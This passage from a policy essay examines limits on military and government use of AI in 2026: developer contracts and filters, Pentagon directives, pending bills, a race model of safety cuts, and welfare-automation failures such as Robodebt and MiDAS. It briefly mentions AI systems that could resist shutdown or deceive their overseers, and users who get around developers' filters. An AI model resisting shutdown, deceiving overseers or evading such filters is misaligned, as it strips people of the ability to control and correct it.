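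OpenAI also says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he does not believe the contract contains such a provision, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work in the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, the two new clauses OpenAI published do not mention the NSA.

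### Pledges that changed

A company that can add a limit over a weekend can also remove one that quickly. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Biddle recounts, Google reversed its ban on using its AI for surveillance and for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Neither company needed legislative approval, and both now supply the Pentagon.

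Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a different pledge, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told The National (2026) that even Anthropic had recently revised some of its internal guidelines. He said that AI companies all have voluntary red lines and "they keep breaking them".

His charge fits Google and OpenAI better than it fits Anthropic's two exclusions. The pledge Semafor described was about when Anthropic would build a model, whereas the exclusions restrict what the military may do with one. Anthropic kept the exclusions and lost its Pentagon work. But it had already given up most of its other military restrictions during the negotiations, so its record is a reason to trust those two limits, not its usage policy as a whole.

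Narrowing a rule can also be reasonable. A ban on all military use would stop OpenAI from helping the armed forces defend hospitals' computers or military networks against hackers, an outcome few critics want. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has corrected a clumsy rule or given in to a large customer, because the same managers write the rule and sign the contract.

Google has turned down some military work since it changed its policy. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Two months later it allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The ethics review could keep Google's engineers from building the swarm, but once Google had given up its veto, the company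 could not stop the Pentagon from trying Gemini in a similar system.

Employees had less influence over the second decision. The letter from nearly 600 of them urged the chief executive to refuse classified work. Google signed anyway and, Fortune reported, told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

### What a developer can see

To enforce a limit on use, a developer has to know when a customer breaks it. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a role in a missile strike on an Iranian school. He replied that Anthropic did not have access and did not know "exactly how these models were used", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He nevertheless said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that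 a human makes the final decision.

The Next Web objects that nobody can tell whether the military obeyed the principle unless they know how it used the model. Amodei may have been reasoning from how Maven works, since Palantir says that people approve every target. That is a fair assumption about the system, but it doesn't show what happened in one particular strike.

The case also shows that Anthropic's exclusion is narrow. A weapon is not fully autonomous if an officer makes the final decision, even after only ten seconds' thought. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warns that faster targeting could turn human approval into a "rubber stamp". This could happen without breaching a developer's exclusion on autonomous weapons, and the developer might have no way of finding out.

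OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon addresses part of this problem. The model stays on cloud servers where OpenAI runs the filters, so OpenAI can block a single request and revise the filters when users find a way around them. Anthropic could do neither with the installed copies of Claude. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which its contract does not allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to fly through radio jamming, but a drone with a working radio link could receive its targets from a model on a distant server.

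OpenAI's cleared staff may notice misuse that the filters miss. A contract amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to help military personnel set up and use the system. Biddle reports that the Pentagon can send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in each region. OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. An engineer who sees an analyst compiling files on Americans can ask why, or tell a cleared colleague who runs the filters.

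These employees are not independent inspectors. The engineers' job is to make the system useful to the people they would have to report, and secrecy rules prevent them from complaining to the press. OpenAI's published account omits their number and the share of the use they can examine. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, sees the close cooperation in the contracts as a reason to doubt the companies' limits.

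Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the contract because the Pentagon blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight" before releasing it. The documents released so far on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the companies' contracts for classified networks, which the Pentagon has not released, may include one.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it finds a breach. That would be hard to do during a war, when soldiers may depend on the model, and hard to defend in public if the evidence was secret. Blocking one forbidden request is more practical, so the filters probably matter more than the right to terminate.

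### When a rival takes the contract

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Google signed in April, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Fortune notes that Google could defend its own deal by pointing to the others. If the government simply buys from another supplier when one company refuses, that company loses money without protecting anyone.

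Anthropic's refusal also seems to have helped tighten the surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It made a dispute over contract wording public, and critics then examined OpenAI's terms line by line. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the stronger clause partly by saying that "there was so much focus on this", Axios reported. The Pentagon still got a supplier that had accepted any lawful use, but under a tighter clause than the one signed days before.

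The refusal has also cost Anthropic less than its rivals might have feared. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in October 2026 the company announced a new agreement to sell Claude to civilian agencies and to state and local governments. Anthropic says that about 500 US government organisations use Claude, and that weekly use of its government version has grown about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are roughly right, a developer with many other customers can afford to lose a military contract, though a smaller company might not survive the loss.

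Developers would have more power if they all refused the same uses. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and only a few firms can build frontier models, so a common position is possible. But one capable supplier outside the agreement would be enough to defeat it. If every supplier joined, a handful of companies would together decide what the armed forces may do, and Michael's complaint that this is undemocratic would be much stronger.

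The two companies with the most detailed limits want legislators to set some of the rules. In an interview the day after the designation, Amodei called on Congress to set guardrails (The Singju Post, 2026). OpenAI's national security principles, published in July, describe the company's role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone". OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A statute would apply to any company that took the contract.

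## The case for limits set by legislatures

Advocates of legislative limits on government AI value statutes because anyone can read them, they bind every supplier equally, and a new defense secretary cannot cancel them with a memorandum. Neither a contract nor a usage policy has these features.

A week before Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that "ad hoc haggling" was settling questions that belong to Congress. Castro made a similar case in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding. A Lawfare essay on procurement law calls the current American model "regulation by contract" and finds it "profoundly inadequate", because the rules for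 buying goods were not designed to answer such questions. The most influential supporters of this view in Congress are Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the Senate committees that authorise and fund the armed forces.

A recent change in military policy shows why it matters that legislatures set limits in public. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets and did not publish the new text. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on such systems but does not supply them. Legislators who wanted to authorise the same change by statute would have to defend it in public and vote on the record.

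Legislatures won't necessarily set strict limits. A legislature might allow more than Anthropic would, and people who favour a particular ban may lose the vote. The argument for legislatures is about who should decide, and people who lose a vote can try again at the next election.

### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

No US statute prohibits autonomous weapons, so the specific rules on them come from the Pentagon. Commanders must also obey the law of war, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that an officer releases over a valley to find and destroy rocket launchers would qualify.

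Such a drone needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Michael's post) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The drone must stop, or consult its operator, if it cannot complete the attack within the intended time and area. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

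Before the military fields the drone, the under secretary for acquisition takes Michael's place, and the three officials need results from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. They also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended. Operators must know how to switch it off, somebody must monitor changes in its data and surroundings, and lawyers must have finished their review. If a later change to the algorithm, the mission or the kinds of target goes well beyond what the officials approved, the officials must repeat both of their reviews.

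Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people. Michael's examples of the drone swarm and the hypersonic missile would probably fall under it. An operator would have to be able to stop the system but would not have to approve each shot.

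Another exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. This category depends on what the Pentagon intends rather than what the weapon could do. If a drone's software could choose targets but the Pentagon intends an operator to choose them in every mode, the drone counts as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to basic disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

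The directive also treats finding, suggesting and ranking targets as semi-autonomous functions if an operator makes the final choice. Targeting software like Maven can therefore avoid senior review no matter how quickly the operator approves its suggestions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

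Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require manual control. A human can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon "which can then operate autonomously" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). An officer might release one drone into a square kilometre for ten minutes, or fifty drones into a province for a week. The directive requires the time and area to match the commander's intentions, but it sets no maximum for either. It also does not specify how much the officer must know about the people inside the area.

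The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop for every attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may describe current practice. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the directive's 2023 edition when it was issued, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

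The deputy defense secretary can also waive the two rounds of approval in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four approving officials. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. The department must still test the weapon and obey the law of war, and under a 2025 law it must notify Congress within 30 days.

Together, the reviews would catch many bad designs, and few armed forces publish anything as detailed. But everyone who grants an approval or a waiver answers to the defense secretary, and a secretary who wants a weapon badly enough can get it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which worked with Human Rights Watch on the review, warned that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. The rules can also change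 quickly. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year.

### Location data that the government buys

Surveillance law contains more outright prohibitions, but they were easier to rely on when the government had to demand people's records from a phone company. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of phone-location records for an American city. A data broker collected them from weather apps and games, and each record gives a phone's advertising ID, its coordinates and the time.

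The office gives the file and property records to an AI model. The model works out where each phone is at night, matches the address to an owner and adds the owner's name. It then records where that person works, which clinic they visited, whether they attend a mosque and whether they joined a march in June.

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, may not stop the government from buying location data without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company, but the police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it bought. A 1986 statute bars phone and internet companies from giving customer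 records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover a broker that gets its data from apps.

Once the office files profiles under people's names, the Privacy Act of 1974 requires it to publish a notice that it keeps such files. The Act also bars the office from recording how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. That should rule out the entries about the mosque and the march. But these rules cover only records that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. If an analyst asks the model which phones were at the march, government lawyers could argue that the rules do not apply because the search is by place.

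Pentagon intelligence offices must also follow internal rules on collecting and keeping information about Americans, but those rules count information anyone can buy as publicly available. NSPM-11 bars AI from being used to "enable unauthorized surveillance", according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). However, officials who approved buying the information can reply that they authorised the surveillance.

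These rules mostly govern how the office obtains and stores the data. None of them requires the office to get separate permission before using a model to combine the data into profiles of named people.

The House tried to close part of this gap in April 2024 by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 219 to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The American Civil Liberties Union supported it, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

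### The bills of 2026

Most of the 2026 proposals compete for a place in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that its language largely follows a bill by Reed and Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it.

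The Senate text would turn the directive's review process into law. Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise them and stop an attack, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. But the committee did not try to stop autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the new requirements make it more specific. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the text does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

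The Senate text is firmer on nuclear weapons, and would prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out. Without that ban, a president could make the launch decision personally while choosing from a list of targets that a model had drawn up.

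The House Armed Services Committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures that identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Liang finds the Senate text less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals.

Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed some of the broadest prohibitions. It would bar Pentagon funding for AI used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police conducted it, or that would violate the Privacy Act. This might change very little in the location-data example, because if police can buy the same records without a warrant, the warrant test does not stop the intelligence office either.

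Her wording on weapons has the opposite problem. It would cut off money for any system that enables the "autonomous or semiautonomous" delivery of a nuclear weapon, and it uses the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09, which includes a missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator. Read literally, the ban might cover guided nuclear missiles the United States already has. It would also exclude advanced AI that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" resist shutdown or deceive its overseers, which might rule out most frontier models.

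By mid-November 2026 Congress had not finished the defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total spending and possible renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expects the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

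Their chances may then improve, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) counted at least 255 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, including independents who sit with the party. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so on those counts supporters would need 35 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Congress overrode his veto of the defence bill in January 2021.

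The Pentagon also has ways to proceed without Congress. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Congress must authorise by statute. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo from the project's leaders. They plan to consult Congress, but write that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation arrives. A new law is most likely to constrain the department if it prohibits a use or withholds money, since the secretary cannot delegate a power that Congress has taken away.

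### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the best-known AI statute, bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates AI in policing and welfare. But it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so their parliaments would have to write any limits on those uses.

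The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends its surveillance software to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use. In the location-data example, a European police force would have to comply with the AI Act and data protection law, while a military intelligence service would answer mainly to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Europe's legislators have shown that they can agree on detailed public rules for civilian AI, but the act offers no model for a limit on targeting.

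A treaty could reach further. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on particularly harmful weapons. According to the Harvard clinic's 2023 review, the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the states that had consistently resisted negotiating a binding agreement. The expert group in the talks had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement, without specifying whether it would be binding, and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations, but a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige any of them to give up a weapon.

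### Speed, definitions and rivals

Legislatures are slow, as critics say. Ten months after Hegseth's memorandum on any lawful use, Congress had not finished a bill in response. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that Congress has only a limited ability to regulate government AI in advance, because building and using such systems involves so many choices. This is a good reason not to write test procedures into law, but a much weaker reason not to require that a human decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, because that rule needs no revision when a new model comes out.

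Definitions are harder to keep current. Foushee's amendment would classify a system as advanced if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 exceeded that figure in 2020, so the threshold would cover models no longer considered advanced. The amendment would also adopt the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as it stands on the day the law takes effect. This would stop the Pentagon from loosening the ban by changing the directive, but the fixed definition may become outdated.

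Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force it to revisit them. But if Congress were deadlocked, the limits would lapse, and one of the main attractions of a statute is that it lasts. It would be better to make the prohibition permanent and put only the technical definitions on a timetable, with the old definitions staying in force until Congress approves replacements.

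The objection about rivals is strongest for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine says that adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But none of the main bills would require human approval for every shot. Congress could also allow a fixed-term waiver, provided someone outside the Pentagon had to approve any extension.

Other limits depend much less on what rivals do. China gains no military advantage if the Pentagon stops profiling Americans who attend marches. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, but it suggests that an American law requiring human control would not make the United States give up a capability that China intends to keep.

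## Whether pressure makes governments deploy too early

A government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to deploy AI before it finishes testing. So does a minister who has promised savings by the next budget, or an official who is judged by how many systems the office launches. Deploying quickly can be the right choice, since a missile-detection tool that enters service a year sooner may save lives even if it makes mistakes. A deployment comes too early when further checks would have prevented more harm than the delay would have caused.

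### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about rivals into a small mathematical model in which two teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, on the assumption that precautions slow it down, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

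A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values its rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that m and e are both 1, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and both have chosen a safety level of 0.9. If one team drops to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.009. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival reasons the same way.

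Each team gains by cutting safety further until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from another cut equals the loss. At this equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Both teams would be better off at complete safety, where each would expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25, but neither can trust the other to stay there.

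In general, equilibrium safety is m/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. If m is 0.4 and e is still 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. When m is small, the teams' abilities differ little, so a small cut in precautions is more likely to decide the race. Halving the hostility in the original example (m = 1, e = 0.5) leads both teams to choose complete safety. Adding competitors lowers safety, because with n teams the formula becomes m/(ne). Five fully hostile teams with m = 1 choose a safety level of only 0.2.

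Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster in the original example rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting precautions. The chance is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. In that case the stronger team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, so it can be careful if its lead is long but takes almost no precautions if it is barely ahead.

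### From building to deploying

The model describes teams that build an AI, whereas a government usually decides whether to deploy one that already exists. In the model, whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. A government that adopts a targeting tool six months after its rival can still catch up, and may learn from the rival's mistakes, so it gains less by skipping tests. The exception is a government already at war, which may be unable to wait six months.

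In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But any government that deploys a faulty system can do harm, even if it deploys late. However, a deployment is easier to reverse than the model's disaster. An agency can give a tool to 50 users, count the errors and withdraw it, although this doesn't help the people those errors have already hurt.

A team's choice of safety also depends on how much of a disaster's harm it suffers. In the model, every team suffers all of it. An army whose drone attacks its own troops is in roughly that position, but a benefits agency that wrongly bills its claimants may suffer very little at first, and may even record the money as savings. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but their model can easily be extended to include it. If the people deciding suffer only a fraction h of the harm, equilibrium safety becomes hm/(2e). With m = 1 and e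 = 0.5, teams that suffer all the harm choose complete safety, and teams that suffer half of it choose 0.5.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate any real risk, since nobody has measured m or e for the United States and China. The model shows how sensible people could deploy too early. Finding out whether governments do so requires looking at what they order and what their officials then do.

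### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth introduced the any-lawful-use term in a broader AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a six-page memorandum on 9 January. He described military AI as a lasting race in which "speed wins" and set deadlines to match.

| What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each military department, combatant command and defence agency names at least three projects to follow seven "pace-setting" ones | 8 February 2026 |
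| The chief digital and AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 9 April 2026 |
| Contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" wording | 8 July 2026 |
| The seven pace-setting projects give users their first demonstrations | 9 July 2026 |
| The chief digital and AI office arranges with suppliers to be able to deploy new models | Within 30 days of each model's public release |

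The seven projects include GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The 30-day rule is the hardest to reconcile with careful testing. Hegseth made it a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wants more time risks losing the contract. Thirty days may be enough to check how well a new model summarises policy documents, but it is probably too short to test how a targeting system using that model behaves under jamming and with tired operators. The order requires only that the Pentagon be able to deploy the newest model that quickly, so a commander could keep the older one for critical work. But Hegseth also wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

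Hegseth told the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The sentence could mean that testing is an obstacle or that testers face obstacles. Either way, a new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Most of the Pentagon's rules on AI are departmental policy, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, so the board could waive most of them, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

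The board cannot waive an act of Congress. According to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, a defence act passed only weeks before the strategy requires the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing its major AI systems, with testing procedures and security requirements. The act also created a faster testing route for software. Kraus suspects the Pentagon will apply the framework with less attention to safety than Congress intended. The unfinished defence bill for 2027 also includes a proposed framework for rapid deployment.

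In the most quoted line of the strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. Kraus reads the line as a sign that the Pentagon tolerates more risk from AI than Congress does. But Hegseth may have meant imperfect agreement among officials. He gave a version of the line in a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". In the Pentagon, staffing a document means sending it round the offices for comment. On either reading, he was telling subordinates to go ahead before some check was complete.

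Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and his one sentence comparing them covers uses for which the comparison could easily come out differently. A clumsy summary of a travel policy does very little harm, so delaying a summarizing tool for a year to improve it would be foolish. An error by a tool that proposes targets can kill people, and the benefit of having that tool a month sooner depends on whether there is a war.

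The strategy also says how Hegseth will judge his officials. They must report monthly on how fast they deploy, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its "mission impact". Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The only test he ordered of a model's answers is the objectivity benchmark, which is meant to exclude "ideological tuning". The AI office could define mission impact to include errors, but Hegseth did not ask for error rates or accident reports. An official who delays a launch to fix a fault will therefore look worse in the monthly figures than one who launches anyway, perhaps for some time.

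Personal pressure adds to the incentive to deploy early. Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A tester who finds a problem has to decide whether reporting it would count as blocking progress.

The White House had been more balanced. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Hegseth cites as a basis for his strategy, told the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while ensuring that its use is "secure and reliable", as MeriTalk reported. Hegseth kept the demand for security in places, but he set deadlines for adoption and none for reliability.

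### What happened after the order

The order to hurry has had uneven effects. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. An official still told her that the department was "moving at wartime speed". Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the approval for ChatGPT followed "months of security testing".

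So the Pentagon can still delay a popular product, even under heavy political pressure. But the approval certified that the hosting was secure enough for sensitive unclassified data. A model can pass such a test and still give wrong answers, because the test covers who can access the data.

The Pentagon has meanwhile published plenty of figures on AI use. In June 2026 it was advertising a 1,775 percent increase, but the quality of the resulting work remained unproven, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). One would expect this from an organisation that rewards adoption.

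For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the tool in real operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the tool once it was in use. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably have no monitoring plan.

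The Pentagon's AI oversight office had permission to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon told GAO it was unlikely to fill the rest. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. GAO has also warned that staff cuts at the office overseeing realistic weapons tests will make it hard to check whether weapons work.

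This neglect began before Hegseth's strategy. The council that coordinates responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before the memorandum, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Their explanation suggests a milder kind of pressure, in which nobody abolishes a check but other work keeps the people responsible from running it. The strategy makes this harder to fix because Hegseth set deadlines for the deployment work but not for the checks.

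Tracing a particular accident to haste is harder. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that CNN's sources connected a false intelligence report to Hegseth's push for AI, but an analyst can also misuse a chatbot in a department that isn't rushing to adopt AI.

### Two systems that averaged people's income

Civilian agencies began automating decisions before armies began using frontier models, and courts and inquiries have examined some of the results in detail. None of these agencies had a foreign rival, so their records show what other kinds of pressure can do.

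Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to recover overpaid welfare. The government announced it in the May 2015 budget and expected it to save more than A$1 billion. The software took a person's annual earnings from tax records and divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It then compared that average with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits.

The Australian tax year runs from July to June. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. The software averaged the earnings over the whole year, which gave A$1,000 a fortnight. The student truthfully reported no earnings from January onwards, but the software treated the A$1,000 as hidden income in each of those fortnights. The agency demanded the benefits back unless the student could produce old payslips. The scheme used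 fixed rules, with no machine learning. Before it began, staff had examined about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its height, the system generated about 20,000 a week.

Officials knew about the flaw before the launch. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law, which required benefits to be calculated fortnight by fortnight. The royal commission's 2023 report, which called the scheme "crude and cruel", found that the proposal to ministers left out this problem. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so his reasoning stayed out of public view and the letters continued.

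The scheme's error rate depends on what counts as an error. In early 2017, officials acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who had received a first letter owed nothing. But every debt based only on averaging was unlawful, even if the person owed something. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put these debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The government gave up averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people billed, with help from legal aid lawyers.

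Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS. The state had borrowed billions of dollars from the federal government to pay benefits after the 2008 recession and wanted to reduce its costs. It launched MiDAS in October 2013 and reportedly let go about a third of the agency's staff. The software looked for differences between what workers and employers had reported, and sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS could record the case as fraud without human involvement.

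MiDAS also worked mostly by fixed rules, though many accounts describe it as AI. The state could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found that 20,965, or 93 percent, were not fraud. Reports usually put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

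Early warnings came from judges, who kept overturning the findings on appeal, and from lawyers, who complained to the US Labor Department. The agency stopped fully automated fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after claimants and a trade union sued it in federal court. In 2022 it agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a separate lawsuit.

More time before launch would have helped in Michigan. If staff had run the software on 200 old cases and read the files, they would have found the error rate within weeks. In Australia, officials already knew that averaging was unlawful and had more than a year to act on it. No test could have made it lawful, so the government should not have launched the scheme at any point.

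### A learned risk score and a language model

In 2013 the press reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits they were not entitled to, and politicians demanded a crackdown. The Dutch tax agency introduced a machine-learning model, trained on past childcare benefit claims, that scored each new claim by how likely it was to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The riskiest claims went to an official, who was not shown why the model had picked them.

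The harshest step was a human decision by the agency, which read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The agency's anti-fraud work also had to recover enough money to pay for itself, so the programme lost money on every family it cleared.

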